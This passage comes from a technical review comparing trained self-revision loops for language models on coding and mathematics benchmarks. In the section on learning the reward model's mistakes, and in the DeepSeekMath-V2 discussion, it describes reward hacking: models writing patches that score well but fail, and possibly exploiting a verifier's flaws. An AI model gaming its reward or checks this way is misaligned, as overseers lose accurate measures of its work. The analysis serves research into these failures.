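The loop added less than the training did. RL raised the number of issues solved in one attempt from 137 to 179 out of 500, and a single attempt by the RL model beat the best of 30 from the SFT model. The researchers then compared three ways of using the RL model: up to 50 independent patches with a reward model choosing, the same with unit tests choosing, and up to 20 patches over four rounds of the loop. All the results fell between about 175 and 205 issues, so the choice of method changed the result by at most about six percentage points. The loop did well for the number of patches it used. The totals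 don't separate the issues that a round fixed from those it spoiled, so the rates f and s can't be calculated.

The comparison between SFT and RL is uneven. The RL model went through mutation SFT and then trained on fifteen times as many issues, with a reward model that provided information about which patches work. Because mutation SFT used another model's patches, the result is consistent with the distribution shift that Kumar and colleagues found. But it can't show that SFT would fail with equal data and patches from the current model.

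Zeng and colleagues also tested whether RL needs the earlier patches. They trained a model with classical SFT and then RL, with no earlier patches in the prompts and no potential-based reward, which subtracts old scores. The model got better at single attempts but didn't improve over rounds. They attribute this mainly to the missing potential-based reward. Given the baseline argument, however, the more likely cause is that the model had no practice at reading earlier patches. A run that kept those patches in the prompt and rewarded only R(x, y) would show which explanation is right.

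Of the three sampling temperatures tested (0.7, 1.0 and 1.2), the higher ones, which make the model's choices more random, gave better results over four rounds. At low temperature the patches in a batch tend to repeat one another, so the next prompt contains five patches with the same idea.

Zeng and colleagues measured 16.6 seconds per issue for the loop, but that covers only one revision, since a budget of ten patches allows two rounds of five. Four rounds take longer, and each round must wait for the previous one to finish, whereas independent patches can all be generated at the same time.

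### The scorers that stayed

The reward model did much of the work in training. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 56,797 patches for 1,889 issues, each labelled by whether it resolved the issue. The formatting term also contained a scorer, because besides checking syntax it gave credit for similarity to the reference patch. That idea came from Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, who used text similarity as a reward for training on real software projects. Zeng and colleagues tried the two signals separately:

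| Training | Issues solved (of 500) | Patches with valid syntax | Solved, as a share of valid patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation SFT only | 137 | 427 | 32% |
| RL, similarity only | 141 | 478 | 29% |
| RL, reward model only | 171 | 404 | 42% |
| RL, both | 179 | 471 | 38% |

The model learned from similarity to write well-formed patches, but learned little about solving issues. Nearly all the gain came from the reward model, which was trained on patches already known to succeed or fail. The RL model works without a scorer in the loop because a scorer was used to train it.

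The system's best-known result also depended on a final selector. Satori-SWE-32B solved 41.6% of the issues. Zeng and colleagues compare this with 41.0% for Wei and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model, which needed 500 patches per issue. To get 41.6%, the system generated 25 patches per round and pooled 50. It dropped any patch that failed the project's existing tests, ranked the rest by five new tests that another trained model had generated to reproduce the bug, and kept the top two. The reward model then chose between them. If no patch passed, the reward model chose from all 50.

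The system solved 35.8% of issues with one attempt per issue and no selector. The score was 38.9% with 10 patches, 40.2% with 25 and 41.6% with 50. At 25 patches per round, 50 patches allow only one revision. If the score for 25 patches comes from the first round alone, then the revision and the doubling of the pool together added 1.4 points, or seven issues. The headline figure of 41.6% is therefore poor evidence for self-evolution, much weaker than the tests with five unselected patches.

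All these scores are low by current standards. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a results table from 1 September, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark. The gap is partly due to the software around the models, since the newer systems are agents that can run commands and see the results, while Satori-SWE writes its patches without running anything. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to the surrounding software and the token limits raised scores significantly.

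EvoScale thus tested a model that failed on most issues at its first attempt, which left a lot of room for revision. A model that succeeds on 97% of issues at its first attempt has very little room, and even if it fixed half its failures in a round, it would have to break fewer than one in 65 of its correct patches to improve overall.

### Five wrong patches and a right one

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, the RL model starts from five wrong patches and writes a correct one. The issue concerns xarray, a library for tables of numbers with several dimensions. A user tried to sum a 2 × 3 table over both dimensions at once, with a setting that requires a minimum number of valid entries, and got an error message that the setting works for only one dimension.

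The function responsible has two faults. At the top, it checks whether the user asked for more than one dimension and, if so, stops with the error. Further down, it counts the entries using the size of one dimension instead of multiplying the sizes to get six. The user's report suggested a fix for the count. All five patches followed that suggestion and left the check alone, so the program would still stop before reaching the corrected line.

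The model's review missed this. It described the five patches as essentially identical, called their key insight correct, and found a problem only in the count. The model then wrote a patch that corrected the count and added the missing step, replacing the error at the top with a statement that does nothing. The new patch's comments on the count match those in the first of the five patches word for word, so the model was reusing earlier work and adding to it.

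The review therefore doesn't explain the correction. Training rewarded only the patch and never checked whether the review was accurate. The model had also learned to write reviews from DeepSeek-V3, which had access to the answer but had to hide this, so the reviews may reflect the real reasons for a change even less. Something in the model's processing of the code led it to edit the check, and it might have done the same without seeing any earlier patches. One chosen example can't show how often that happens.

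The example does show a possible advantage of always rewriting over methods such as PAG, which revise an answer only after judging it wrong. Here the verdict on a broken patch was favourable, so a model that acted on it would have kept the patch. But a model that always rewrites risks breaking correct patches in every round.

In a second example, the issue is missing brackets in printed formulas, and two of the five patches are right. The three wrong ones differ from the right ones only in the rule for when to add brackets. This time the review did point out that the first patch's threshold might be too low. In a third example, all five patches correctly pad a year to four digits, and the review approved them all. Zeng and colleagues chose the three examples to show what the model must be able to do when all, some or none of the earlier patches are wrong.

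### Learning the reward model's mistakes

Zeng and colleagues describe RL as a way to internalise the reward model's guidance, but the model can also internalise the reward model's errors. Suppose the reward model gives 0.9 to patches that fix the case in the bug report but break another one, and 0.8 to patches that handle both correctly. RL then makes the first kind more common. In the loop, five of these patches go into the next prompt, and the model has learned to write more like them. A final selector that uses the same reward model will also choose one of them. The project's existing tests might catch the fault, so they are worth including in the final step.

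The results show signs of such errors. Training with the reward model alone cut the number of valid patches from 427 to 404, so the model had evidently learned to write some patches that scored well but didn't parse. Selection by the reward model also became unstable as the number of independent patches grew. A larger pool contains more wrong patches that the reward model overrates, and one is enough to cause a wrong selection.

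In Hou's experiment with a faulty grader, training kept most of its gain when one verdict in ten was wrong. That is only somewhat reassuring, because the errors were random, and random errors tend to cancel over many attempts. If a reward model always overrates the same kind of patch, its errors don't cancel, because they push every update in the same direction.

The problem can get worse as training goes on. *EvoRS* (2026), which studies rewards for open-ended tasks, reports that a reward system can separate good responses from bad ones early in training but fail later because the model's responses have changed. EvoScale's reward model was trained on other systems' patches for 1,889 issues, then used to score a changing model on 22,102 issues. SCoRe relies on a penalty for moving away from the original model, but EvoScale set this penalty to zero. Training stopped after one pass through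 the data, however, which limited how far the model could drift.

Many bugs have more than one good fix, but the similarity term gives less reward to a fix that looks unlike the reference. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents (2026)*, a survey, raises a similar concern about systems in which a language model screens candidate patches. If the model repeatedly favours familiar edits, it can suppress the unusual ones that the search is meant to preserve.

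Still, the absorbed errors can't have outweighed the real improvement. The reward didn't use SWE-bench's tests, yet the number of issues solved rose over the rounds along with the reward score. Comparing reward scores with test results patch by patch would show how much of the rise in score came from patches that were still wrong.

### Later versions of the idea

No other team appears to have published a replication of the EvoScale experiment, but several have built on similar ideas. The closest is ExIt, a method from Meta described in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach, 2025). Like EvoScale, it trains a model on single revisions and then runs it for many rounds. ExIt takes the earlier answers in its prompts from the model's own recent attempts, and favours those that the model sometimes revises successfully and sometimes doesn't. This deals with distribution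 shift more directly than EvoScale's stored patches do.

Its reward is the improvement in score as a share of the largest improvement possible, with any decline counted as zero. The baseline argument doesn't apply to this reward, because counting declines as zero changes which answers earn more than others. If the old answer scores 0.5, a new one that scores 0.8 earns 0.6, while one that scores 0.2 earns nothing, the same as leaving the answer alone. On problems where an answer is either right or wrong, revising a right answer earns nothing whatever the result, so the model gets no training in leaving right answers alone.

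The mathematics test had no selector. Llama 3.2 with three billion weights revised its answers sixteen times:

| Held-out mathematics problems (%) | Accuracy after 16 revisions | Change from first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.4 | −0.4 |
| Ordinary RL (GRPO) | 18.7 | +1.1 |
| RL with revision steps | 19.6 | +1.2 |
| Full ExIt | 20.4 | +2.0 |

On most of the test sets, the full method was still correcting more answers than it spoiled after sixteen revisions, although the starting answers in training had been through fewer than two revisions on average. This loop is longer than EvoScale's four rounds, and the result supports the view that practice at single revisions can carry over to long loops. But the gain is small, and ordinary RL achieved about half of it with no practice at revision. The full method also included prompts and bonuses that encouraged varied answers. On a set of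 tasks that required calling software tools, Jiang and colleagues found that the simpler version with revision steps gained 3.4 points over four revisions, while the full method gained 1.2.

Other successors train the model to improve its work but keep a selector. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) divides training equally between solving a problem from scratch and improving an earlier solution. In use, the system produces a solution each way and keeps the better one, so a bad revision takes extra time but doesn't make the result worse.

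Chen and colleagues kept more of the scorer than that. Their model sees the right answers to each batch of practice questions before it rewrites the instructions, and a search procedure can return to any earlier version that scored well on a separate set of questions. To test whether the search was necessary, they ran an untrained model with and without it. Average accuracy on the database questions was 62.2% with the search and 59.8% when each rewrite started from the latest version. On one database, a few bad rewrites lowered accuracy without the search from 56% to below 30%, and it never recovered because every later version built on those rewrites.

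An in-loop selector guards against this danger, and EvoScale's RL model avoided it for four rounds. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with their trained model, so their results don't show whether training would have made the search unnecessary. Their scores are also somewhat inflated, because they report the best of 25 rounds, measured on the same questions that guided the search.

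## Longer loops without a scorer

EvoScale's model kept improving its patches for four rounds, while SCoRe's answers stopped improving soon after the second attempt, probably because they became less like the answers in training. A long loop also accumulates text, since each round can add thousands of words of reasoning.

Writing one very long answer doesn't avoid these problems. RL normally trains a model on answers up to some maximum length. Given room for a longer answer, the model either stops early or keeps writing past anything it practised, and the extra text tends to be wordy and repetitive. *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier methods stretched the useful length to three or four times the training maximum before accuracy stopped rising. The paper's own method goes much further by keeping every round short.

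### Reasoning from a summary

Each round of Reasoning Cache has three steps:

1. The model reads the problem and the latest summary, then reasons for up to 16,000 tokens.
2. It combines this reasoning with the old summary in a new summary of one or two paragraphs.
3. The program discards the reasoning and passes on only the new summary.

The loop returns the answer from the last round, even if an earlier round had a better one. It therefore has no selector, either during the loop or at the end.

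One problem is to find different square numbers that together use each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once and have the smallest possible sum. In the first round, the model found 1, 9, 25, 36 and 784, which add up to 855. In its summary, it described this as the only valid set it had found after many trials. It began the next round by checking the digits of the proposed squares one at a time.

Short rounds also take less computation. A language model compares each new token with all the tokens before it, so an answer of N tokens takes roughly N²/2 comparisons. Twelve H-token rounds take about 12 × H²/2 comparisons in total, while a single answer of 12H tokens takes about (12H)²/2, twelve times as many.

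The loop helped even without special training. Wu and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-weight model, on 30 problems from the November 2025 edition of HMMT, a mathematics tournament for school students. Accuracy rose from 39.8% on a single attempt to 56.7% after twelve rounds. When they instead kept the whole previous answer in the prompt and asked for an improved version, as in Self-Refine, accuracy reached only 50.0%. Summaries that recorded just the answer worked worse than summaries of two or more paragraphs, so the model evidently used the earlier working as well as the answer. In most later rounds it checked something in the summary. In others it tried a new approach or repeated the old one, and it rarely ignored the summary and started again.

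A version of the same model that specialises in long reasoning gained less from the loop. It sometimes left important details out of its summaries or ignored important details when it read the summaries. A model that is better at solving problems can therefore be worse at building on its own summaries.

### Training on stored summaries

The training rewards right answers that start from a summary:

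maximise E[ r(y) ], with y drawn from the model given the problem and a summary.

For each practice problem, the model runs three rounds of the loop. The program picks two of the resulting summaries, and the model writes eight answers from each. Each answer scores 1 if it matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO compares the eight answers that share a summary. The quality of the summary cancels out of that comparison, so the model gets no extra reward for improving on a bad summary.

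EvoScale did not test keeping earlier work in the prompt while basing the reward only on the new answer. Here that combination produced a model that improves over many rounds. This supports the view that EvoScale's model learned to revise more from practising on earlier patches than from having their scores subtracted. The evidence is indirect, though, because the two experiments differ in task, model and length of loop.

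In the second stage of training, the program stores the summaries and starts new practice rounds from them, so each pass through the data reaches three rounds deeper without regenerating the earlier ones. Some stored summaries come from older versions of the model, but this does little harm because the model reads them and isn't trained to reproduce them. On the 2025 AIME, an American math competition, the second stage with stored summaries added 2.7 points to accuracy with a budget of one round and 9.4 points with twelve. Without stored summaries, it added only about 4 points at twelve rounds. Practice on later summaries helped most in later rounds, as one would expect if drift had been limiting the model's accuracy.

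The next table compares the loops after twelve rounds on the two competitions and after sixteen on the other two sets. IMO-AnswerBench contains rewritten olympiad problems, and FrontierScience contains problems in physics, chemistry and biology.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | HMMT, November 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | FrontierScience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one attempt | 46.0 | 39.8 | 40.9 | 23.3 |
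| Standard RL, one attempt | 54.8 | 48.3 | 42.1 | 21.5 |
| Self-refinement, untrained | 53.8 | 50.0 | 45.8 | 27.8 |
| Self-refinement, trained | 60.4 | 61.3 | 52.2 | 33.5 |
| Summary loop, untrained | 59.4 | 56.7 | 46.3 | 29.5 |
| Summary loop, standard RL | 66.0 | 60.2 | 53.4 | 33.5 |
| Summary loop, trained for it | 74.9 | 66.3 | 58.0 | 34.1 |

The paper's best-known result is a rise on HMMT from 40% to nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, or 32 rounds. The 40% matches the untrained model's score on one attempt, so the rise combines the effects of training and extra rounds. After twelve rounds, the total gain was 26.5 points. Looping the untrained model accounts for 16.9 of those points, and training added the other 9.6. The loop kept improving far beyond the three rounds that the model ran at a time in training, but the last twenty rounds added only three or four points.

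RL also improved self-refinement on HMMT, from 50.0% to 61.3%. Practice at revising therefore helps even when the full previous answer stays in the prompt. On HMMT, training added slightly more to self-refinement than to the summary loop, but one problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences there mean little. On IMO-AnswerBench, training added 6.4 points to self-refinement and 11.7 to the summary loop.

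Standard RL, which trains the model on single attempts, also made the summary loop more accurate. Training for the loop itself added another 4.6 to 8.9 points in mathematics but only 0.6 in science. All the training problems were mathematical, so the science results suggest that looping also helps in a new subject, but they give little sign that the gains from loop training carry over.

Wu and colleagues also tried to train the model to write better summaries, rewarding each summary by the share of next-round attempts that got the right answer. Used alone, this training left the model no better than the untrained one. They say this is because even an excellent summary of a hard problem earns nothing if every attempt in the next round fails. The main method has a related weakness, because a round that rules out a tempting approach earns no reward if its own answer is wrong, even though it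 may be valuable later.

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, handle credit differently in a similar loop. Their model decides for itself when to summarise and when to stop. It first learns the routine through SFT and then trains by RL with one reward for the whole sequence of rounds:

reward = correct × [ 1 − ((n − 1)/m)² ],

where "correct" is 1 or 0 for the final answer, n is the number of rounds used and m is the maximum. If m is 5, a right answer earns 1 after one round, 0.84 after three and 0.36 after five. Every round shares the reward, so an early summary gets credit if it leads to a right answer later. A wrong answer always earns 0, which removes any incentive to give up early just to save rounds.

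The method raised a 1.5-billion-weight model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 21%, 9% more than ordinary RL on a single long answer. On the 2025 AIME, it took about a third less time than reasoning in one long answer.

### Problems that repeated sampling missed

A loop can raise average accuracy just by making a model more reliable on problems it already sometimes solves. To test for gains beyond this, Wu and colleagues used problems on which the untrained model had failed in all of 256 independent attempts. They ran sixteen loops of sixteen rounds on each problem and counted it as solved if at least one loop ended with the right answer. By this measure, called pass@16, the untrained model solved 20% of the problems and the trained model solved nearly 35%.

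Sixteen loops of sixteen rounds also produce 256 answers, so the loops solved some of these problems with about as many answers as the failed attempts had used. Bad luck in the original attempts can't explain much of this. A problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts has a 60% chance of going unsolved in 256, but sixteen new attempts would solve it only about 3% of the time. Choosing problems that the untrained model had failed, without applying the same test to the trained model, does give the trained model a slight advantage in the comparison.

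To benefit from a pass@16 of 35%, a user would have to recognise a right answer among sixteen. A single loop's accuracy on these problems must be below 35%. The result shows that the loop reaches answers that independent sampling seldom finds, but a final selector would still be useful on problems this hard.

Majority voting is the usual way to use extra compute without a scorer. On IMO-AnswerBench, a vote over sixteen single-round answers did significantly worse than one loop of sixteen rounds with the same total budget. This held for both the untrained and the trained model. However, the loop takes longer to run.

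Wu and colleagues expect their method to help less on problems that require a long search through many possibilities. A short summary can record that a lemma holds or that one approach failed, but it can't list hundreds of combinations the model has already tried.

### Merging random groups of answers

When a loop keeps only one summary, a mistake in that summary can lead to errors in every later round. Recursive self-aggregation, a method from Venkatraman and colleagues, keeps a population of answers instead. In their main tests, the model first writes 16 answers to a problem. The program then draws 16 random groups of four, and the model reads each group and writes one improved answer. The 16 new answers replace the old ones. After ten rounds, the program submits one answer at random.

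In one problem, the model had to add up all the divisors of 9! (the product of the numbers from 1 to 9) that end in 1. All four answers in one group included the point that a multiple of 5 can't end in 1, but only the fourth added that an even number can't either. The merged answer used both facts, which left only products of 3s and 7s to check. The model arranged these in a table, which none of the four answers had, and found 1, 21 and 81, which add up to 103. Majority voting would have compared only the final numbers, without using the fourth answer's point about even numbers.

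Venkatraman and colleagues compared methods on another version of Qwen3-4B's task set and limited each answer to 8,192 tokens, so the scores below aren't comparable with those for Reasoning Cache. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, the puzzles test pattern recognition, and SuperGPQA contains multiple-choice questions that require specialist knowledge.

| Accuracy (%) | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Puzzles | SuperGPQA |
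|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 42.3 | 41.9 |
| Self-refinement, ten rounds | 53.3 | 39.2 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 43.5 |
| Majority vote over 160 answers | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 46.1 | 48.2 |
| One merge of four answers | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 48.6 | 45.9 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 47.4 |

Every row used the untrained Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On AIME, the lead over majority voting is about one and a half problems out of 30. The lead on HMMT is nearly four problems, and the gain over one attempt on LiveCodeBench is about 75 problems out of 1,055, which is much firmer evidence. Ordinary voting doesn't work on programs because two correct programs rarely match. Voting did slightly better than merging on SuperGPQA, where the answers are single letters and success depends more on knowledge than on reasoning the model can recombine.

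Reading more than one answer at a time helped a lot. The biggest improvement came from reading two answers instead of one, and on most tasks reading more than three added little. The method also helped a much stronger model, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 37.8% to 59.3%.

### How a population loses a right answer

The right answer can spread through the population or disappear from it. Suppose only one of the 16 answers is right. Each random group of four has a one in four chance of including it, so it appears in four of the 16 groups on average. Let q be the chance that the model writes a right answer when exactly one of the four in front of it is right. If groups of four wrong answers never produce a right one, the next round contains 4q right answers on average. The right answer therefore tends to spread if q is above 1/4 and to die out if it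 is below. For groups of size k, the threshold is 1/k.

Even above the threshold, the population can lose its only right answer by chance. If q is one half, the expected number of right answers doubles from one to two. But each of the 16 new answers has only a one in eight chance of being right, so the chance that all of them are wrong is (7/8)^16, or about 12%. An in-loop selector that recognised the right answer could keep it in the population.

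Once every answer is wrong, the model seldom produces a right one. Maheswaran and colleagues measured how often Qwen3 models merged four answers into a right one on AIME 2025. The rate was 0% when all four were wrong and 100% when all four were right. For OpenAI's open models on HMMT, the rates were 3% to 9% and 99%. In these tests, merging mostly spread solutions that were already present, though it could improve how the model presented or combined them.

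This explains why Venkatraman and colleagues saw pass@1 approach pass@N over the rounds. At the start, many populations contain both right and wrong answers. Later, most are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so picking one answer at random is almost as good as picking the best of 16. By then, neither a final selector nor further rounds can improve the results much. In their mathematics tests, pass@N stayed fairly stable, so the right answers mostly survived. On LiveCodeBench it fell by 6% to 8%, so the populations for some problems lost every correct program.

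They also measured the diversity of the answers, using a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. On AIME, diversity rose after the first merge and then fell steadily. It fell faster with larger groups because each new answer drew on more of the population. Larger populations stayed more diverse and could eventually perform better, but good ideas took longer to spread through them. With only ten rounds, very large populations did slightly worse on AIME and on a set of game puzzles.

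Accuracy rose with the number of rounds on nearly every task. The clear exception was the set of pattern-recognition puzzles in the table, where accuracy began to fall after five rounds. Running a loop for longer can therefore make outputs worse, and without a scorer the system has no outside signal to stop.

Maheswaran and colleagues found a stronger form of diversity loss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. When one model did all the writing and merging, the diversity of the answers and the chance that at least one was right both fell over the rounds. Combining different models kept both higher, presumably because the models make different mistakes. The first round mattered most. On AIME 2025, a pair of small Qwen3 models reached 88% when the stronger one wrote the first answers and the weaker one merged them, but 65% when they swapped roles.

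Their system uses a model's confidence in a group of answers, measured from its token probabilities, to decide which model should merge them. It needs no outside scorer, but it uses scores to guide the loop, so it isn't a pure test of self-evolution. With strong models, it reached 97.5% on ARC-AGI-2. Population methods can take a lot of compute. Recursive self-aggregation, for example, can generate 500 to 700 times as many tokens as a single answer.

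### Training a model to merge

Ordinary RL trains a model on prompts that contain only a problem, but the merging loop's prompts also include several attempted solutions. Venkatraman and colleagues tested whether this mismatch matters by training two copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 16,000 mathematics problems and 12,000 puzzles, with automatic checks of the answers as the reward. One copy's prompts contained only the problems, while half of the other's also contained four answers written by the original model.

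They then ran each model through ten rounds of merging. After standard RL, the loop was less accurate than with the untrained model on four of five tasks. Training that included merging beat standard RL on all five tasks and the untrained model on all but AIME. It also produced a large gain on LiveCodeBench, although the training problems included no programming, which makes it more likely that the model learned something general about combining answers.

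Venkatraman and colleagues attribute the failure of standard RL to distribution shift, since the model was never trained on prompts that contain several solutions. Diversity loss may also contribute, because the loop has fewer different ideas to merge if standard RL makes the first answers more alike. Giving both trained models the same initial answers could separate these explanations.

Wu and colleagues provide a partial check by testing several versions of the same model in a smaller merging loop on HMMT. The untrained model scored 66.3% and the standard RL model 64.8%, a difference of less than half a problem. The model trained on summaries scored 70.2%, although it had never practised merging. In the summary loop, standard RL had improved accuracy from 56.7% to 60.2%. Standard RL therefore doesn't damage every kind of loop, but practice with earlier work in the prompt seems more useful,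 and some of that skill carries over between loops.

Both methods train the model on a single step, on the assumption that a series of good steps will produce a good final result. In the merging experiment, the four answers the model practiced merging were all first attempts, so it never trained on the more uniform populations of later rounds. Reasoning Cache's stored summaries come closer to covering the whole loop. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest training on several merging rounds at once, so that the reward would account for losing an idea that is needed in a later round.

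### Models trained to criticise their own work

None of these loops has the model judge its answer in a separate step. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model to write criticism. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model attempts a problem, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model criticises the attempt, and the Llama model tries again. The Qwen model is available only during training.

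In the method most relevant to loops, the smaller model also learns to predict the criticism. The extra training objective is

minimise E[ −log π(c | x, y) ],

where x is the problem, y is the attempt and c is the larger model's criticism. This is SFT on the criticism, alongside RL on the answers. After training, the model can write its own criticism and use it to revise.

Criticism can point to the faulty step even when every attempt fails, whereas a reward of 0 gives the model little information about how to improve. On Knights and Knaves, puzzles about who is lying, the untrained model was right only 5.8% of the time, so almost every attempt earned a reward of 0. Standard RL raised accuracy on one attempt to 37.3%, and also training the model to predict criticism raised it to 88.0%. On 500 problems from MATH, accuracy was 37.6% before training, 52.6% with standard RL and 56.7% with criticism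 prediction added. These accuracies are for the first answer, so much of the benefit appeared before any revision.

Song and colleagues then let the models criticise and revise their own answers for up to five rounds on both tasks. Accuracy improved over the first few rounds and then levelled off. Models that had learned to predict criticism improved more, but not for more rounds.

They also tried rewarding a model's own criticism when the next answer was right, without using the larger model's criticism as a target. On mathematics, this model gained no more from revision than one whose criticism had not been trained. Wu and colleagues failed similarly when they rewarded summaries according to the answers that followed. In both cases, the reward for one text depended on whether the model then succeeded at a different and possibly much harder task. Training on the larger model's criticism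 avoids this problem, but then part of the smaller model's ability to judge itself comes from a stronger model.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge mathematical proofs, which can't be assessed by checking the final answer alone. They had found that their proof-writing model could use a separate verifier's criticism to improve a proof, but when it judged its own proofs, it tended to call them correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

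They first asked mathematicians to score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, then trained a verifier to predict the scores. A verifier could predict a low score correctly while inventing the reason for it, so they trained a second judge to check whether the faults it named were real. The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. Apart from a check on format, its reward was

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

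where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the model's own score and m is the quality of its written assessment. With a good assessment, a correct proof that the model recognises as correct earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits that it is worthless and 0 if it claims that the proof is perfect. Honesty about a failure pays something, but much less than fixing it.

The researchers tested the model on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could revise a proof up to seven times and stopped when it gave the proof a perfect score. The average quality of the final proofs rose substantially as the researchers allowed more attempts. The proofs that the model itself rated highest among 32 were also much better than average.

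This loop needs no outside scorer after training, but the model itself decides when to stop. Stopping can protect a correct proof from further changes, but it can also preserve a flawed one that the model accepts. The evaluation has a related weakness because the researchers used their own final verifier as the judge. If the writer had learned to exploit a flaw in the verifier during training, this test might have missed it.

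Human experts checked the results of a larger search. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for university students in which the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proof. One model both wrote and judged the proofs, so the search used no outside scorer. But it still relied on selection, because it judged each proof 64 times and kept the 64 highest-scoring proofs for the next round. The competition results are therefore strong evidence that a model can be trained to judge its own proofs, but they provide little evidence about whether a loop can work without selection.

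### Outside mathematics

These loops have different ways of passing work from one round to the next, but all the trained models learned from outside feedback.

| Method | Feedback in training | What happens between rounds | Practice material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Cache | answer key | model summarises its work | mathematics |
| InftyThink+ | answer key | model summarises and decides when to stop | mathematics |
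| Recursive self-aggregation with RL | answer key and puzzle checkers | model merges random groups | mathematics and puzzles |
| RL from text feedback | larger model's criticism and scores for answers | model criticises its work | mathematics, puzzles and stories |
| DeepSeekMath-V2, revising one proof | verifier trained on experts' scores | model judges its proof and may stop | mathematical proofs |

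DeepSeekMath-V2 came closest to training without human labels. In the last two rounds, repeated judgments by its verifiers replaced the experts' labels entirely, but those verifiers had first been trained on human scores.

Mathematics suits these methods because a short answer is easy to check in training and a partial result can be useful in the next round. Loops also helped on science questions, programming and visual puzzles. The text-feedback method improved stories too. On one writing test, standard RL raised the score from 4.20 to 6.83 out of 10, and predicting criticism raised it to 8.40. Those scores were for first drafts, and the five-round tests covered only puzzles and mathematics.

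Two experiments on writing instructions for other models suggest that gains can stop quickly. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) trains a model by RL to revise the written instructions that an agent uses for tasks such as managing files and booking travel. The model sees what happened when the agent followed the instructions, so it has outside feedback in every round. Average success rose from 67.3% to 70.7% after one revision and 76.6% after two, then fell to 75.3% after the third. The drop is only about two tasks, but there is no sign that the third revision helped.

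In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to write prompts for another model. It reads ten of the other model's attempts at a task, each marked right or wrong, and writes general instructions for the whole task. Its reward is the other model's accuracy when following those instructions. The researchers trained it only to write prompts from scratch, but they also tested whether it could revise prompts.

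When the trained model revised prompts written by its untrained version, accuracy on the Enigmata puzzle collection rose by 9.6 points. Starting from the same prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.8 points and Claude Opus 5 gained 2.0. When each model revised its own prompts, almost all the gains were below three points, even though the models saw new attempts and their marks. The exception was the untrained Qwen model, which gained about nine points on a planning task where its first prompts had been weak.

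The untrained model's prompts gave about 40% accuracy on Enigmata, so the 9.6-point gain brought the revised prompts to about 50%. Prompts that the trained model wrote from scratch gave 51.6%. The trained model may therefore have improved the weaker prompts mainly by replacing their contents with what it would have written anyway, rather than through a strong ability to revise. That would also explain why it had so little to add to its own prompts.

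## Program-search experiments that vary the selection step

Most experiments on trained loops compare whole methods, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from selection. To measure that, researchers have to keep the model and the task fixed and change only the rule that decides which outputs go into the next prompt. Builders of program-search systems often do this. In these systems, a language model rewrites a program from an archive, called the parent, into a new version, called the child. An automatic evaluator runs and scores the child, and the system adds the child and its score to the archive. The same method works for prompts, which an evaluator can score by how well a model performs with them.

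Unlike EvoScale's model, most of the models in these experiments were not trained to improve unselected outputs. The comparisons therefore measure how much a model without this training depends on selection, but they don't show how much the training could reduce that dependence.

### Choosing a parent

Suppose the archive holds four programs, A to D, with scores from 0.9 down to 0.3. The system could pick a parent at random, or it could always pick the best one, which is called greedy selection or hill climbing. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe rules that lie between these. One ranks the programs and picks each with a probability proportional to

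rank^(−α).

With α = 0 the choice is random, and as α grows the rule approaches greedy selection. Another rule gives each program the weight

σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 / (1 + number of children),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and λ sets how strongly the score counts. The second factor steers the search away from programs that the model has already rewritten many times. With α = 1 and λ = 10, the rules give these chances:

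| Program | Score | Children so far | Random | By rank | Greedy | By score and children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 3 | 25% | 48% | 100% | 20% |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 25% | 24% | 0% | 66% |
| C | 0.6 | 1 | 25% | 16% | 0% | 12% |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2% |

The last rule favours B because A already has three children, which cut A's weight to a quarter. Random choice gives D as many rewrites as A, which wastes effort unless D contains an idea that the others lack.

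The evaluator scores every child under all these rules, including random choice. It also makes the final selection, because the system reports the highest-scoring program from the whole search. The reported score therefore can't fall, even if later children are worse.

Even if the parent were chosen at random, the evaluator could affect the prompt. ShinkaEvolve, for example, shows the model several high-scoring programs alongside the parent. Recursive self-aggregation, which merges random groups of unscored answers, comes much closer to a loop without selection.

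### Restarting, climbing and spreading the effort

Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the parent program on the problem of packing 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The first gave the model the original program every time, with no feedback. The second, hill climbing, always used the best program so far, and the third used the rule based on scores and children. The third did best, hill climbing improved quickly at first and then stalled, and restarting from the original program did worst.

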